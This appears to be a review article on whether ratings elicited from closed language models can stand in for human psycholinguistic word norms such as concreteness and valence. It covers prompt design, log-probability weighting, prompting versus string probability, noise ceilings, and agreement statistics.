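# Ratings from closed language models as proxies for human norms, and what prompting cannot show about how they are produced

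## Human word norms, language models and what a closed model shows

A word norm is the average rating that a sample of people gave a word on a scale, published for other researchers to use. Psychologists have collected norms since at least the 1960s for properties such as how concrete or pleasant a word's meaning is, or how early people learn the word. More recently, they have begun collecting the same ratings from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If a prompt asks how concrete *bicycle* is on a scale from 1 to 7, a model such as GPT-4o returns a number, and across thousands of words these numbers tend to correlate with the human averages.

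Many of these studies use closed models, which outsiders can query only through the owner's service. A researcher can collect as many ratings as the budget allows and still know very little about how the model produced them. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants the ratings for.

### One word through a norming study

In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman describe how they collected concreteness ratings for words such as *atom* in early 2013. (A lemma is the dictionary form of a word.) They divided 63,039 entries into lists of 300 and posted the lists on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Raters first read that a concrete word refers to something a person can experience directly through the senses or through action, and that the easiest way to explain it is to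 point or demonstrate. An abstract word depends on other words for its meaning. The examples included *couch* for concrete words and *justice* for abstract ones. Raters then indicated "how concrete the meaning of each word is for you", from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or typed N for a word they didn't know.

Every list began with ten calibrator words, including *shirt*, *infinity* and *grasshopper*, to show raters the whole range of the scale. Another 29 control words, which had ratings in an older database, were spread through the rest of the list. Raters took about 14 minutes to complete a list and were paid 75 cents for it.

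The team then excluded non-native speakers, raters who gave every word the same number, and lists whose ratings for the control words correlated only weakly with the older ratings. On 149 lists the correlation was strongly negative. The team assumed that these raters had read the scale backwards, and reversed their scores. Most words had at least 25 observations. The team kept a word only if at least 85% of raters knew it.

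*Atom* has a mean rating of 3.34, between *sailing* at 4.17 and *loving* at 1.73, and this mean is its norm. The published file also gives each word's standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings scatter around the mean. The scatter matters a good deal in the middle of the scale. A mean of 3.34 would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 if every rater chose 3 or 4, but about 2 if the raters split between 1 and 5, in which case nobody would have given a rating near the norm.

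It is also somewhat unclear what the raters were judging. The instructions stressed all the senses and action, yet *deafening* got 1.41, close to the bottom of the scale, although people in another study had given it the maximum rating for hearing. Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that their raters had relied mostly on sight and touch, as raters in older studies had. So even with people, a norm records how a group answered a question, and the wording of the question is an imperfect guide to how they arrived at their answers.

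### The Glasgow and Lancaster norms

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) reports ratings of words on nine scales. Three of them cover emotion: arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), valence (how positive or negative it is) and dominance (how much in control it makes a person feel). The other six are concreteness, imageability (how easily the word calls up a mental picture), familiarity, age of acquisition, semantic size (how big the thing or idea is) and gender association. Each rater judged the same words on all nine scales, so differences between the scales do not come from differences between groups of people.

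The Glasgow team also presented 379 ambiguous words, such as *bank*, both alone and with a hint, as in *bank (money)* or *bank (river)*, to different raters. The raters came from the University of Glasgow community, their mean age was just under 22, and 72% were women. Norms are averages over a particular group of people, so a model that matches the Glasgow norms matches the average ratings of this group.

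For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) reused Brysbaert's word list and asked people how far they experience what each word refers to through six senses: touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and interoception (sensing what goes on inside the body). They also asked how far people experience it by acting with five parts of the body: the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. *Lemon* scores 4.45 out of 5 for taste. The narrower questions made raters more hesitant. About 90% of the concreteness raters had felt able to rate *languidly*, compared with 46% of the raters asked about the senses.

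Raters answering the body-part questions saw pictures of a human figure with the relevant part marked. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, left those scales out when they compared models with people, because most of the models they tested accepted only text.

| Norms | Collected by | Items | Scales | Raters | Ratings per item and scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
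| Brysbaert concreteness | Brysbaert and colleagues | 39,954 | 1, from 1 to 5 | 4,237 | about 25 |
| Glasgow | Scott and colleagues | 5,553 | 9, from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9 | 829 | about 33 |
| Lancaster | Lynott and colleagues | 39,707 | 11, from 0 to 5 | 3,500 | 18 to 19 |

### What norms are for, and what they cost

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember concrete words better than abstract ones. The two word lists have to differ in concreteness but match on familiarity, emotional tone and other variables that affect memory. Norms make this matching possible, and Bonin et al. (2018) describe controlling such variables as one of the main goals of collecting norms.

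Researchers also use norms as evidence about how the mind handles words. Paivio's dual-coding theory holds that concrete words are easier to remember because they activate perceptual memory codes as well as verbal ones. According to a rival theory, they are easier to remember because they bring supporting contexts to mind. Researchers test such ideas by comparing ratings with behaviour, often how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a real word. Scott and colleagues did this for semantic size with 4,568 words and found that people recognised words for bigger things faster, even after controlling for word length, frequency and the other eight ratings.

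Collecting ratings from people is expensive. The Lancaster team paid $2.75 for each completed list of sense ratings and $2.25 for each list of action ratings. Raters completed 32,456 lists, so their pay came to roughly $80,000 for one language and one set of questions. Brysbaert's team spent about $5,000, but paid raters little more than three dollars an hour. Each new scale or language requires new ratings, and existing sets are hard to combine because they cover different words and draw on different populations. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to fill such gaps.

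Before chat models, researchers predicted norms from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar contexts close together. They fit a statistical model on words that people had already rated, then used it to estimate ratings for the rest. Researchers can prompt a chat model for an estimate without any rated words, but they still need them to check the estimate.

### What a language model does with a rating question

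A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed dictionary. The dictionary of Meta's Llama 3 has 128 thousand tokens; *picture* is one token, while *picnic* is split into two, *pic* and *nic*. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the dictionary comes next. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

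A language model computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, hundreds of billions of them in the largest models, store what the model has learned and stay the same for every prompt. The activations are computed for each input, so *atom* and *bicycle* produce different activations from the same weights. Developers set the weights mainly through pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This is usually followed by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable answers, so that the model replies to a question instead of, for example, continuing it with more questions.

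A model given Brysbaert's instructions and asked to rate *atom* with a number might assign a probability of 0.5 to the token 3 and 0.4 to the token 4, with the rest shared among other tokens (these figures are invented). Interfaces that report these probabilities give their logarithms, called log-probabilities (0.5 becomes about −0.69). A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses a token. At 0, it almost always takes the most probable one, here 3. At 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Someone who sees only the answer 3 can't tell that 4 was almost as probable.

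Many recent models are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. The probability of each possible rating then depends on that text as well as the prompt.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

What the developer releases determines how much of this an outsider can observe. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Llama and DeepSeek are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model, but the training data usually stay private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. One company can release more than one kind of model. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten downloadable models rate words, including two from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and a fully open one, OLMo 3.1, from the research institute Allen AI.

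| What an outsider sees | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-probabilities | for some models | yes | yes |
| Weights and activations | no | yes | yes |
| Training data and code | no | usually not | yes |

How researchers access a closed model can also affect its ratings. A chat website may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. A programming interface lets researchers send each word in a separate request and, on some models, adjust settings such as temperature. In both cases the owner can change the model, so repeating an earlier study exactly may be impossible. Researchers accept these drawbacks because closed models were clearly better at producing norms in 2025, according to the norming guide by Conde and colleagues.

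Log-probabilities used to be the only internal information that some closed models exposed, and the companies have been withdrawing access to them. Conde and colleagues could still calculate ratings from GPT-4o's log-probabilities when they compared models with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must now remove log-probabilities and temperature from a request whenever reasoning is on. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the family.

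Switching reasoning off has not always been enough, either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that they could get the log-probability of the chosen token from several GPT-5 models but got server errors when they requested the alternatives, which are of most interest for a rating.

Google and Anthropic have similar restrictions. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the gap was a bug and was told that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, by design. As of September 2025, Anthropic's interface for software written to OpenAI's format ignored requests for log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.1. The model also rejects any temperature but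 the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models.

To compare how likely such a model is to give a rating of 4 or a rating of 3, a researcher has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts are hard to interpret because each run generates its own reasoning text, so they combine variation in the reasoning with variation in the final choice.

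### Agreement, substitutability and mechanism

Suppose a closed model has rated every word in the Glasgow norms and its ratings rise and fall with the human ones. This establishes *agreement*, which means that the model's ratings are statistically close to the norms and is usually expressed as a correlation across words. Anyone with both sets of ratings can check it without access to the model's internals.

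*Substitutability* is the claim that the model's ratings can stand in for human ones for some stated purpose. It requires more than agreement, and it depends on the purpose. People rated *bicycle* 6.81 for concreteness and *bid* 3.42; GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96. The model's ratings work as well as the human ones for a psychologist who needs one clearly concrete word and one fairly abstract one. They may not for someone who needs the values themselves, since the model's two ratings are further apart than the human ones.

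A claim to know the *mechanism* is a claim about the internal steps and stored information that cause the model to give its rating. A model could output the same 7 for *bicycle* either because its training data contained a published table of norms or because it learned from ordinary text that people ride and paint bicycles.

Conde and colleagues point out in their norming guide that the field has collected data on human performance for over 150 years without knowing how the brain generates them, and that for choosing experimental stimuli predictive power can matter as much as explanation. They also recognise that the parallel between people and models has limits. If the aim is to measure human judgement, a model's rating, unlike a person's, is not an instance of the thing measured, so its validity has to come from comparison with people. Without knowing how the model produces its ratings,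 it is hard to say how far a good match on the words already checked will extend to other words.

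## What an elicited rating is

An elicited rating is the number a language model gives when a prompt asks it to rate a word or other item. Besides the model, the rating depends on the wording of the instructions, the scale, any example words in the prompt, the words that came earlier in the same conversation, the sampling setting, and the rule that turns the model's output into a number. Two researchers who ask GPT-4o to rate *atom* can therefore get different ratings if they make different choices on any of these.

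### A prompt for concreteness

In their norming guide, Conde and colleagues give a concreteness prompt that has worked well for them. In it, they ask the model to rate a word from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). They list *essentialness*, *although* and *hope* as words that would get a 1, and *bat*, *frangipane* and *blackbird* as words that would get a 5. The word to be rated comes next, followed by an instruction to answer only with a number.

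The prompt comes from *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), in which Martínez, Molero and colleagues sought concreteness ratings for phrases such as *bird watcher*. They first tried the instructions that human raters had received, but these were 363 words long, too long to repeat for every phrase. They also tried showing GPT-4o two phrases and asking which was more concrete. The short prompt gave the best results. Its example words, taken from Brysbaert's norms, slightly improved the match with human ratings.

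| Ingredient | Choice made for the phrase ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-4o, through the programming interface |
| Instructions | rate concreteness, answer with a number; no definition |
| Scale | whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
| Example words | three for each end of the scale |
| Surrounding list | none; the full prompt is repeated for each phrase |
| Sampling setting | temperature 0 |
| Rule for the number | mean of the possible answers, weighted by probability |

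The example words (often called anchors) show the model the range of the scale. Conde and colleagues warn that without them, a model may rate every word between 2 and 4. The prompt doesn't define concreteness, whereas Brysbaert's raters read an explanation that referred to the senses, action and pointing. The guide recommends adding a definition if the model might interpret the term differently from the researcher.

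The prompt tells the model to answer only with a number because models otherwise tend to add comments. When the team asked GPT-4o-mini for familiarity ratings with a one-line prompt, it often wrote text before the number, and the ratings were worse than with any other prompt they tried.

Each word goes into a new request. Researchers who send words in lists instead can check whether earlier words influenced later ratings by running the list in two orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the order has probably affected them, or the ratings cover too narrow a range to be reliable.

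A model given a list of words to rate occasionally skips one, sometimes a taboo word and sometimes an ordinary one. A script that pairs words with ratings by position will then mislabel everything after the skipped word. One remedy is to have the model return each word with its rating, but this can make the ratings worse, and the model occasionally returns a different word from the one it was given.

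Small changes in wording and layout can have a surprisingly large effect. In the familiarity study, removing the colon and quotation marks that set off the word lowered the correlation with human ratings by 0.12. Asking for ratings from 10 to 70 and dividing by ten also made the results worse, even though that scale might seem to offer finer distinctions.

Conde and colleagues recommend trying several prompts and comparing the results with human ratings. But a prompt chosen because its ratings match a set of norms will tend to match those norms better than it matches human ratings of new words. They suggest setting aside some human ratings while choosing the prompt and using them only for the final check.

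### From probabilities to a number

Suppose a model has to rate the familiarity of *zucchini* from 1 to 5, and assigns a probability of 0.1 to the answer 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.4 to 5. The most likely answer is 4. The weighted mean multiplies each answer by its probability and adds up the results:

0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3

For another word, the model might assign 0.4 to the answer 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. The most likely answer is again 4, but the weighted mean is 3.7. A researcher who keeps only the most likely answers would record 4 for both words.

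For the phrase *shoot a film*, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.646 to a concreteness rating of 4, 0.346 to a rating of 3, and tiny probabilities to 5 and 2. Martínez and colleagues recorded the probability-weighted mean, 3.66, as the rating. Across 62,889 phrases, these weighted means correlated with human ratings at 0.812, slightly better than the 0.798 for the most likely answers. Weighting improved the correlation more in the familiarity study by Conde and colleagues, by up to 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.30 for the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The weighted means for phrases still clustered around whole numbers, unlike the human averages.

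To calculate a weighted mean, a researcher needs the probabilities of all the likely answers. If the interface reports log-probabilities, one request is enough. This works best when every possible answer is a single token, as the whole numbers from 0 to 999 are for GPT-4o. A rating such as 4.25 takes several tokens, so the researcher would have to follow every possible continuation after the first token.

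If log-probabilities aren't available, the researcher can ask the same question repeatedly at temperature 1 and average the answers. Repeating it at temperature 0 doesn't help. The average is more reliable than a single answer, but it converges slowly. In the *zucchini* example, it approaches 4.3 with a standard error of about 0.13 after 25 requests and about 0.06 after 100.

Researchers may not notice when a closed model doesn't let them choose the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, for instance, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A script written for temperature 0 could therefore run as usual but return randomly sampled answers, and the researcher might report a setting that had no effect.

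It is also unclear whether a hundred answers from one model are like answers from a hundred raters or from one rater asked a hundred times. Conde and colleagues mention a third possibility, that even a single answer is closer to an average over several people. So the spread of a model's answers can't simply stand in for the standard deviation in a table of norms.

### String probability, embeddings and lists of properties

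A weighted mean uses the probabilities of possible *answers* to a question. String probability is the probability of a piece of text itself, with no question asked. For a text *s* made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, researchers usually work with its logarithm:

log P(s) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Linguists use string probability to test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one respect. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as *Every child has studied*, than to the ungrammatical one, *Every child have studied*. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so word frequency and length have little effect on the comparison.

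Concreteness has no obvious minimal pairs. One could compare the probabilities of *A bicycle is concrete* and *A bid is concrete*, but they would also reflect how common the two nouns are and how often people write such sentences. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) ran into this problem with general statements such as *Mosquitoes carry malaria*. The study measured the probability that models assigned to each statement's predicate, such as *carry malaria* after *Mosquitoes*. These probabilities agreed less well with people's ratings of the statements than the models' prompted answers did, probably because the statements differed in every word.

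The distance between two word embeddings involves no prompt or rating scale, and on its own it doesn't show how concrete either word is. Martínez and colleagues report that older predictions, which researchers made from embeddings and fitted to human ratings, already correlated with such ratings at about 0.8 in 2017.

Researchers can also have a model list the properties of a thing. For *lemon* it might write *yellow*, *sour* and *grows on trees*. They then have to decide whether *sour* and *acidic* count as the same property before calculating, say, how many properties lemons and limes share. The result needn't match the rating the model gives when researchers ask it how similar lemons and limes are.

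### Asking a model about language

In 2023, several researchers argued from prompted answers that language models had a poor grasp of language, which made the difference between asking a model and reading its probabilities a serious issue. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) asked whether such answers reflect what a model has learned. To give *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, a model only has to predict the next word, as it was trained to do. To answer a question about which word comes next, it also has to interpret the question and state its prediction as an answer.

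Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in *The archer released the arrow* or *interview*;
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences.

For each task they measured the relevant probabilities directly and also tried three prompts that asked for a judgment. They used the probabilities of the possible answers, such as *Yes* and *No*, for the prompts too, so random sampling did not contribute to the difference between the two methods. A weighted mean of concreteness ratings is also a prompted judgment, even though it is calculated from log-probabilities.

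Direct measurement did best in nearly every comparison. The exceptions included the largest Flan-T5 model and the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well with one of the prompts when choosing between two words. Among models that did better than chance, prompted judgments of grammar were more accurate when the model saw both sentences than when it saw one. The correlation between prompted and direct results fell as the task became less like predicting the next word.

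Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt is not good evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They didn't reject prompting in general, and they noted that some questions are hard to express as a comparison of probabilities. They tested models that were small or early by today's standards and included no examples in the prompts. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities for chat models at the time.

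### Task demands and model size

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied an explanation from developmental psychology to language models. A young child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. If language models face something similar, the gap in performance between an easy and a demanding version of a test should be widest for the least capable models.

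Hu and Frank compared 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompted judgments with direct probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared writing out an answer with choosing from given options. The gap between the two methods generally shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas, though barely so for grammar, and the Pythia models showed little change with size.

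They also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its direct word predictions stopped improving early, while its prompted predictions kept getting better. This fits the idea that a model learns to predict words before it can answer questions about them.

Instruction tuning also seems to matter. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) showed 19 models pairs of Ukrainian sentences labelled A and B and asked which followed the standard language, then asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten of the models gave the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs, so their answers depended almost entirely on position. One of the ten had 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model a third of that size picked the same sentence both times on about two thirds of pairs.

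The direction of a rating scale can be reversed, much as options A and B can be swapped in a multiple-choice question. When Martínez and colleagues reversed their emotional valence scale, so that it ran from 9 to 1, the correlation with human ratings fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so GPT-4o was evidently not just picking numbers by their place in the prompt.

The 2023 result can reverse with larger models. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on English minimal pairs. Prompting was more accurate than comparing string probabilities for models with at least 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for smaller ones. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since both were fairly accurate, they must often have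 been wrong on different pairs.

### When forced choice beats string probability

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) reports larger reversals in tests of whether models understand emphasis. An English speaker can answer *Who did Phil give a book to?* with *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR*, but *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* sounds wrong. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models were all instruction-tuned and had 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

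Pasternak scored each model by the string probabilities of the two sentences, by a forced choice between them, and by a yes-or-no question about each sentence. String probability did better than chance for every model and was the best method for the small ones. Forced choice was significantly better in five combinations of model and prompt, all with models of 12 billion parameters or more. The highest score was 95.3%, from a forced-choice prompt to Gemma 4 31B.

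Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce bold type or capitals unless the context calls for them, and nothing in the context of these sentences does. Both sentences are therefore improbable as output, which may obscure the difference between them. In a forced choice, the marks are already in the input and the model only has to compare the sentences.

If this is right, stranger marks should lower the accuracy of string probability more. Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random symbols, as in *Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday*. Accuracy fell overall, but less for forced choice, which now did significantly better than string probability in twelve combinations. The difference remained after Pasternak adjusted for some methods having started with higher accuracy.

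*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied inferences such as the one from *some* to *not all*, also found higher scores for prompting in nearly all the models it tested. Its evidence is weaker because it measured accuracy as the share of TRUE answers, so a general tendency to answer TRUE would also have raised the scores.

Word ratings look more like Pasternak's yes-or-no questions than like forced choice, since the model sees one item at a time. The yes-or-no questions gave the worst results, and with random symbols those results were close to chance. But in a direct comparison on concreteness, Martínez and colleagues got better results from single ratings than from asking which of two phrases was more concrete. Perhaps the example words in their prompt gave GPT-4o something to compare each phrase with, though they didn't test this explanation.

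### One kind of knowledge or two

Pasternak thinks there may be no single answer to which method measures a model's knowledge of language when prompts and string probabilities give different results. A language model has to interpret the text it receives and produce text in reply, and it may not use the same knowledge for both. On this view, string probability tests something like production and prompting tests something like comprehension, so researchers need both measures.

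Others give priority to string probability. A model could answer questions about grammar from facts it has picked up about grammar, yet rely on something else when it generates sentences. Accurate answers would then be weak evidence of its command of the language. Song and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that prompted answers contain real information about language, but argue that researchers should not confuse it with the knowledge a model uses to generate text. They base this partly on finding no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities. Pasternak objects that this is a null result, and that prompted answers could be informative without such access.

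*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) accepts that production and perception may differ in a model, but it uses token probabilities to measure any difference because Hu and Levy found prompted judgments unreliable.

Pasternak's random symbols make it less likely that the models were repeating facts about emphasis, since no textbook explains that *$:#* marks an emphasised word. A model could still have learned an explicit rule about emphasis and applied it to new symbols. The experiment shows that forced choice can be the more accurate method, but not whether the model uses the same knowledge when it writes.

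For someone who wants to approximate human norms, this disagreement matters less than it may seem. Brysbaert's raters also answered an explicit question about words, so it is natural to compare their answers with a model's answers to a similar question, and there is no better reason to treat a string probability as the model's "true" concreteness rating. The disagreement matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model uses concreteness when it writes a story, because the model might rate words well using knowledge that it doesn't use when writing. Poor ratings are also ambiguous, because the model may lack the relevant information or may have it but fail to express it on the scale. The second possibility would help explain why fine-tuning on a few thousand human ratings can improve a model's ratings of other words.

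## How closely model ratings agree with human norms

Many reported correlations between model ratings and human norms lie between 0.4 and 0.9. A correlation of, say, 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other and how varied the words are.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Suppose each word *i* has a human norm xᵢ and a model rating yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the words. The Pearson correlation is

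r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A word increases the numerator if people and the model both rate it above average or both rate it below, and decreases the numerator if one rates it above average and the other below. The denominator keeps the correlation between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

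The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks, so it is 1 whenever the model puts the words in the same order as people do. Suppose four words have human averages of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and a model rates them 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.84 because the model bunches three of the words at the bottom of the scale.

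### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model wouldn't correlate at 1 with a set of norms, because a new group of raters would give slightly different averages. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach given this variation.

To estimate it, one can start from the reliability of a single rater, which is the correlation to expect between two people's ratings of the same words. Suppose this is 0.25 (an invented figure). The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the mean of *n* raters:

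reliability of the mean = n × 0.25 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.25)

For 33 raters, about the number who rated each word in the Glasgow norms, the reliability of the average rating is 8.25 / 9, or about 0.92. If researchers repeated the study with 33 new people, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.92. A predictor that exactly matched the whole population's averages would have a slightly higher expected correlation with the norms, about 0.96, because only the norms would contain sampling noise. This figure is the square root of the reliability. With ten raters, the reliability would be 0.77 and the same predictor's expected correlation would be 0.88.

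The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with human ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. People sometimes treat the reliability itself as the ceiling, which makes a model look closer to perfect than it is. Martínez and colleagues note that the human concreteness ratings for phrases have an estimated reliability of 0.84, and conclude that GPT-4o's correlation of about 0.8 is close to the maximum. If 0.84 is the reliability of the averaged ratings, the maximum is about 0.92, roughly 0.12 above GPT-4o's correlation.

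The ceiling accounts only for disagreement among raters. An error they all share stays in the average no matter how many raters there are. Brysbaert's raters largely neglected hearing, so a model that gave it proper weight would agree less closely with those norms.

### The number needed to beat

A more familiar comparison is how well one person agrees with everyone else. In the invented example, a single rater's ratings would correlate at about 0.48 with the mean of the other 32, so a model could easily match the mean better than the average person does and still be far below the ceiling of 0.96.

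In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) compared GPT-4 with individual raters in this way. GPT-4 agreed with the human averages at least as well as the average person did on five of the six sets of ratings that allowed the comparison. To find out how many people it would take to do better, Trott (2024) recruited new raters in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* and gave each a short list of items, with several people rating every list. Trott then drew samples of one, two, three or more people from each list's raters, averaged their ratings and correlated the averages with the published norms. The "number needed to beat" is the smallest sample size at which the human averages correlated significantly better with those norms than GPT-4's ratings did.

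| Ratings | GPT-4's correlation with the norms | Average person's correlation | Number needed to beat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relatedness of two uses of a word | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

Iconicity is how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in *slurp*. GPT-4's correlation was lowest for iconicity, yet it took more people to beat GPT-4 on iconicity than on concreteness, because individual people agreed so little about it. The invented numbers show the same effect. A model that correlates at 0.8 with a norm based on 33 people does about as well as the average of seven people if single raters have a reliability of 0.25, but only about as well as the average of two if their reliability is 0.5.

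The figure for valence is weakly supported. After exclusions, Trott had 142 raters for 17 lists, an average of just over eight per list, so samples of 11 can only have come from lists with more raters than average. With Pearson instead of Spearman correlations, no sample size beat GPT-4.

Trott concluded that GPT-4 captures the judgment of a small crowd, at least for these four tasks. Dillion and colleagues had suggested that models might capture the judgment of a very large one, since they learn from the writing of millions of people. GPT-4 may also make different kinds of errors than two or eleven people would. Averaging over more people removes random disagreement, but a model's errors can all go in the same direction.

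### Scale, range and systematic errors

If a model rated every word exactly one point higher than people did, both correlations would be 1 even though every rating would be wrong. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, found a similar problem when they had four models rate 695 English words that children learn early. On the scale for how easily a person can physically interact with the thing a word refers to, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. But their distribution was quite different, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.39, where 0 means two distributions are identical.

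Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave phrases more extreme concreteness ratings than people did. Selecting all the phrases rated above 4 would therefore produce a different set from the model's ratings than from the human norms. The researchers suggest using the ranks of a model's ratings instead of the ratings themselves for some purposes.

The correlation also depends on how widely the human norms vary across the items. Suppose a model's ratings equal the norms plus random errors, and that the norms have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.25. The correlation is then 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If a researcher keeps only words whose norms have half the original standard deviation, the variance of the norms falls to 0.25, and the correlation drops to about 0.71 even though the model's errors are no larger.

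Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 short descriptions of books and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how typical each book was of a genre. For the mystery genre, they used 500 mysteries and 500 other books, each rated by about ten people. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 over all the books, but at 0.69 among the mysteries alone. For romance, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.66. Part of the high overall correlation comes from telling mysteries apart from other books, which is easier than deciding which of two mysteries is more typical.

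The team also compared GPT-4's and people's ratings of how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of each party. The ratings correlated at 0.85 for the Democratic Party and 0.78 for the Republican Party. Among tweets by Republicans, however, the ratings of how typical a tweet was of the Democratic Party correlated at only 0.42, which is the relevant figure for a study of which Republicans sound most like Democrats.

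A high correlation can also hide large errors on one kind of item. Trott asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 3,500 verb pairs, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.81. But GPT-4 rated antonyms as more similar than people did, by an average of 2.53 points. It also overrated the similarity of *reap* and *sow*, *die* and *kill*, and other verbs that are associated but don't mean the same thing. Opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, and earlier methods based on word contexts had the same weakness. GPT-4 also overrated how related two meanings of a word are, as in *toast the strudel* and *toast the host*.

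A model's ratings can agree fairly well with human ratings on each of two scales and still get the relation between the scales wrong. In the Glasgow ratings that Trott used, words with higher valence tended to have higher arousal (r = 0.31). In GPT-4's ratings, the relation was weakly negative (r = −0.16), although its valence and arousal ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.76 and 0.66, respectively.

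### Emotion, concreteness and other word properties

Trott tested GPT-4 on all nine Glasgow scales, using the ambiguous words with hints, such as *bow (ribbon)* and *bow (ship)*. GPT-4 read nearly the same instructions as the human raters and gave one answer per item and scale at temperature 0. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Scale | Correlation | Scale | Correlation | Scale | Correlation |
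| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | 0.81 | Age of acquisition | 0.72 | Arousal | 0.66 |
| Valence | 0.76 | Familiarity | 0.71 | Gender association | 0.47 |
| Imageability | 0.74 | Semantic size | 0.69 | Dominance | 0.39 |

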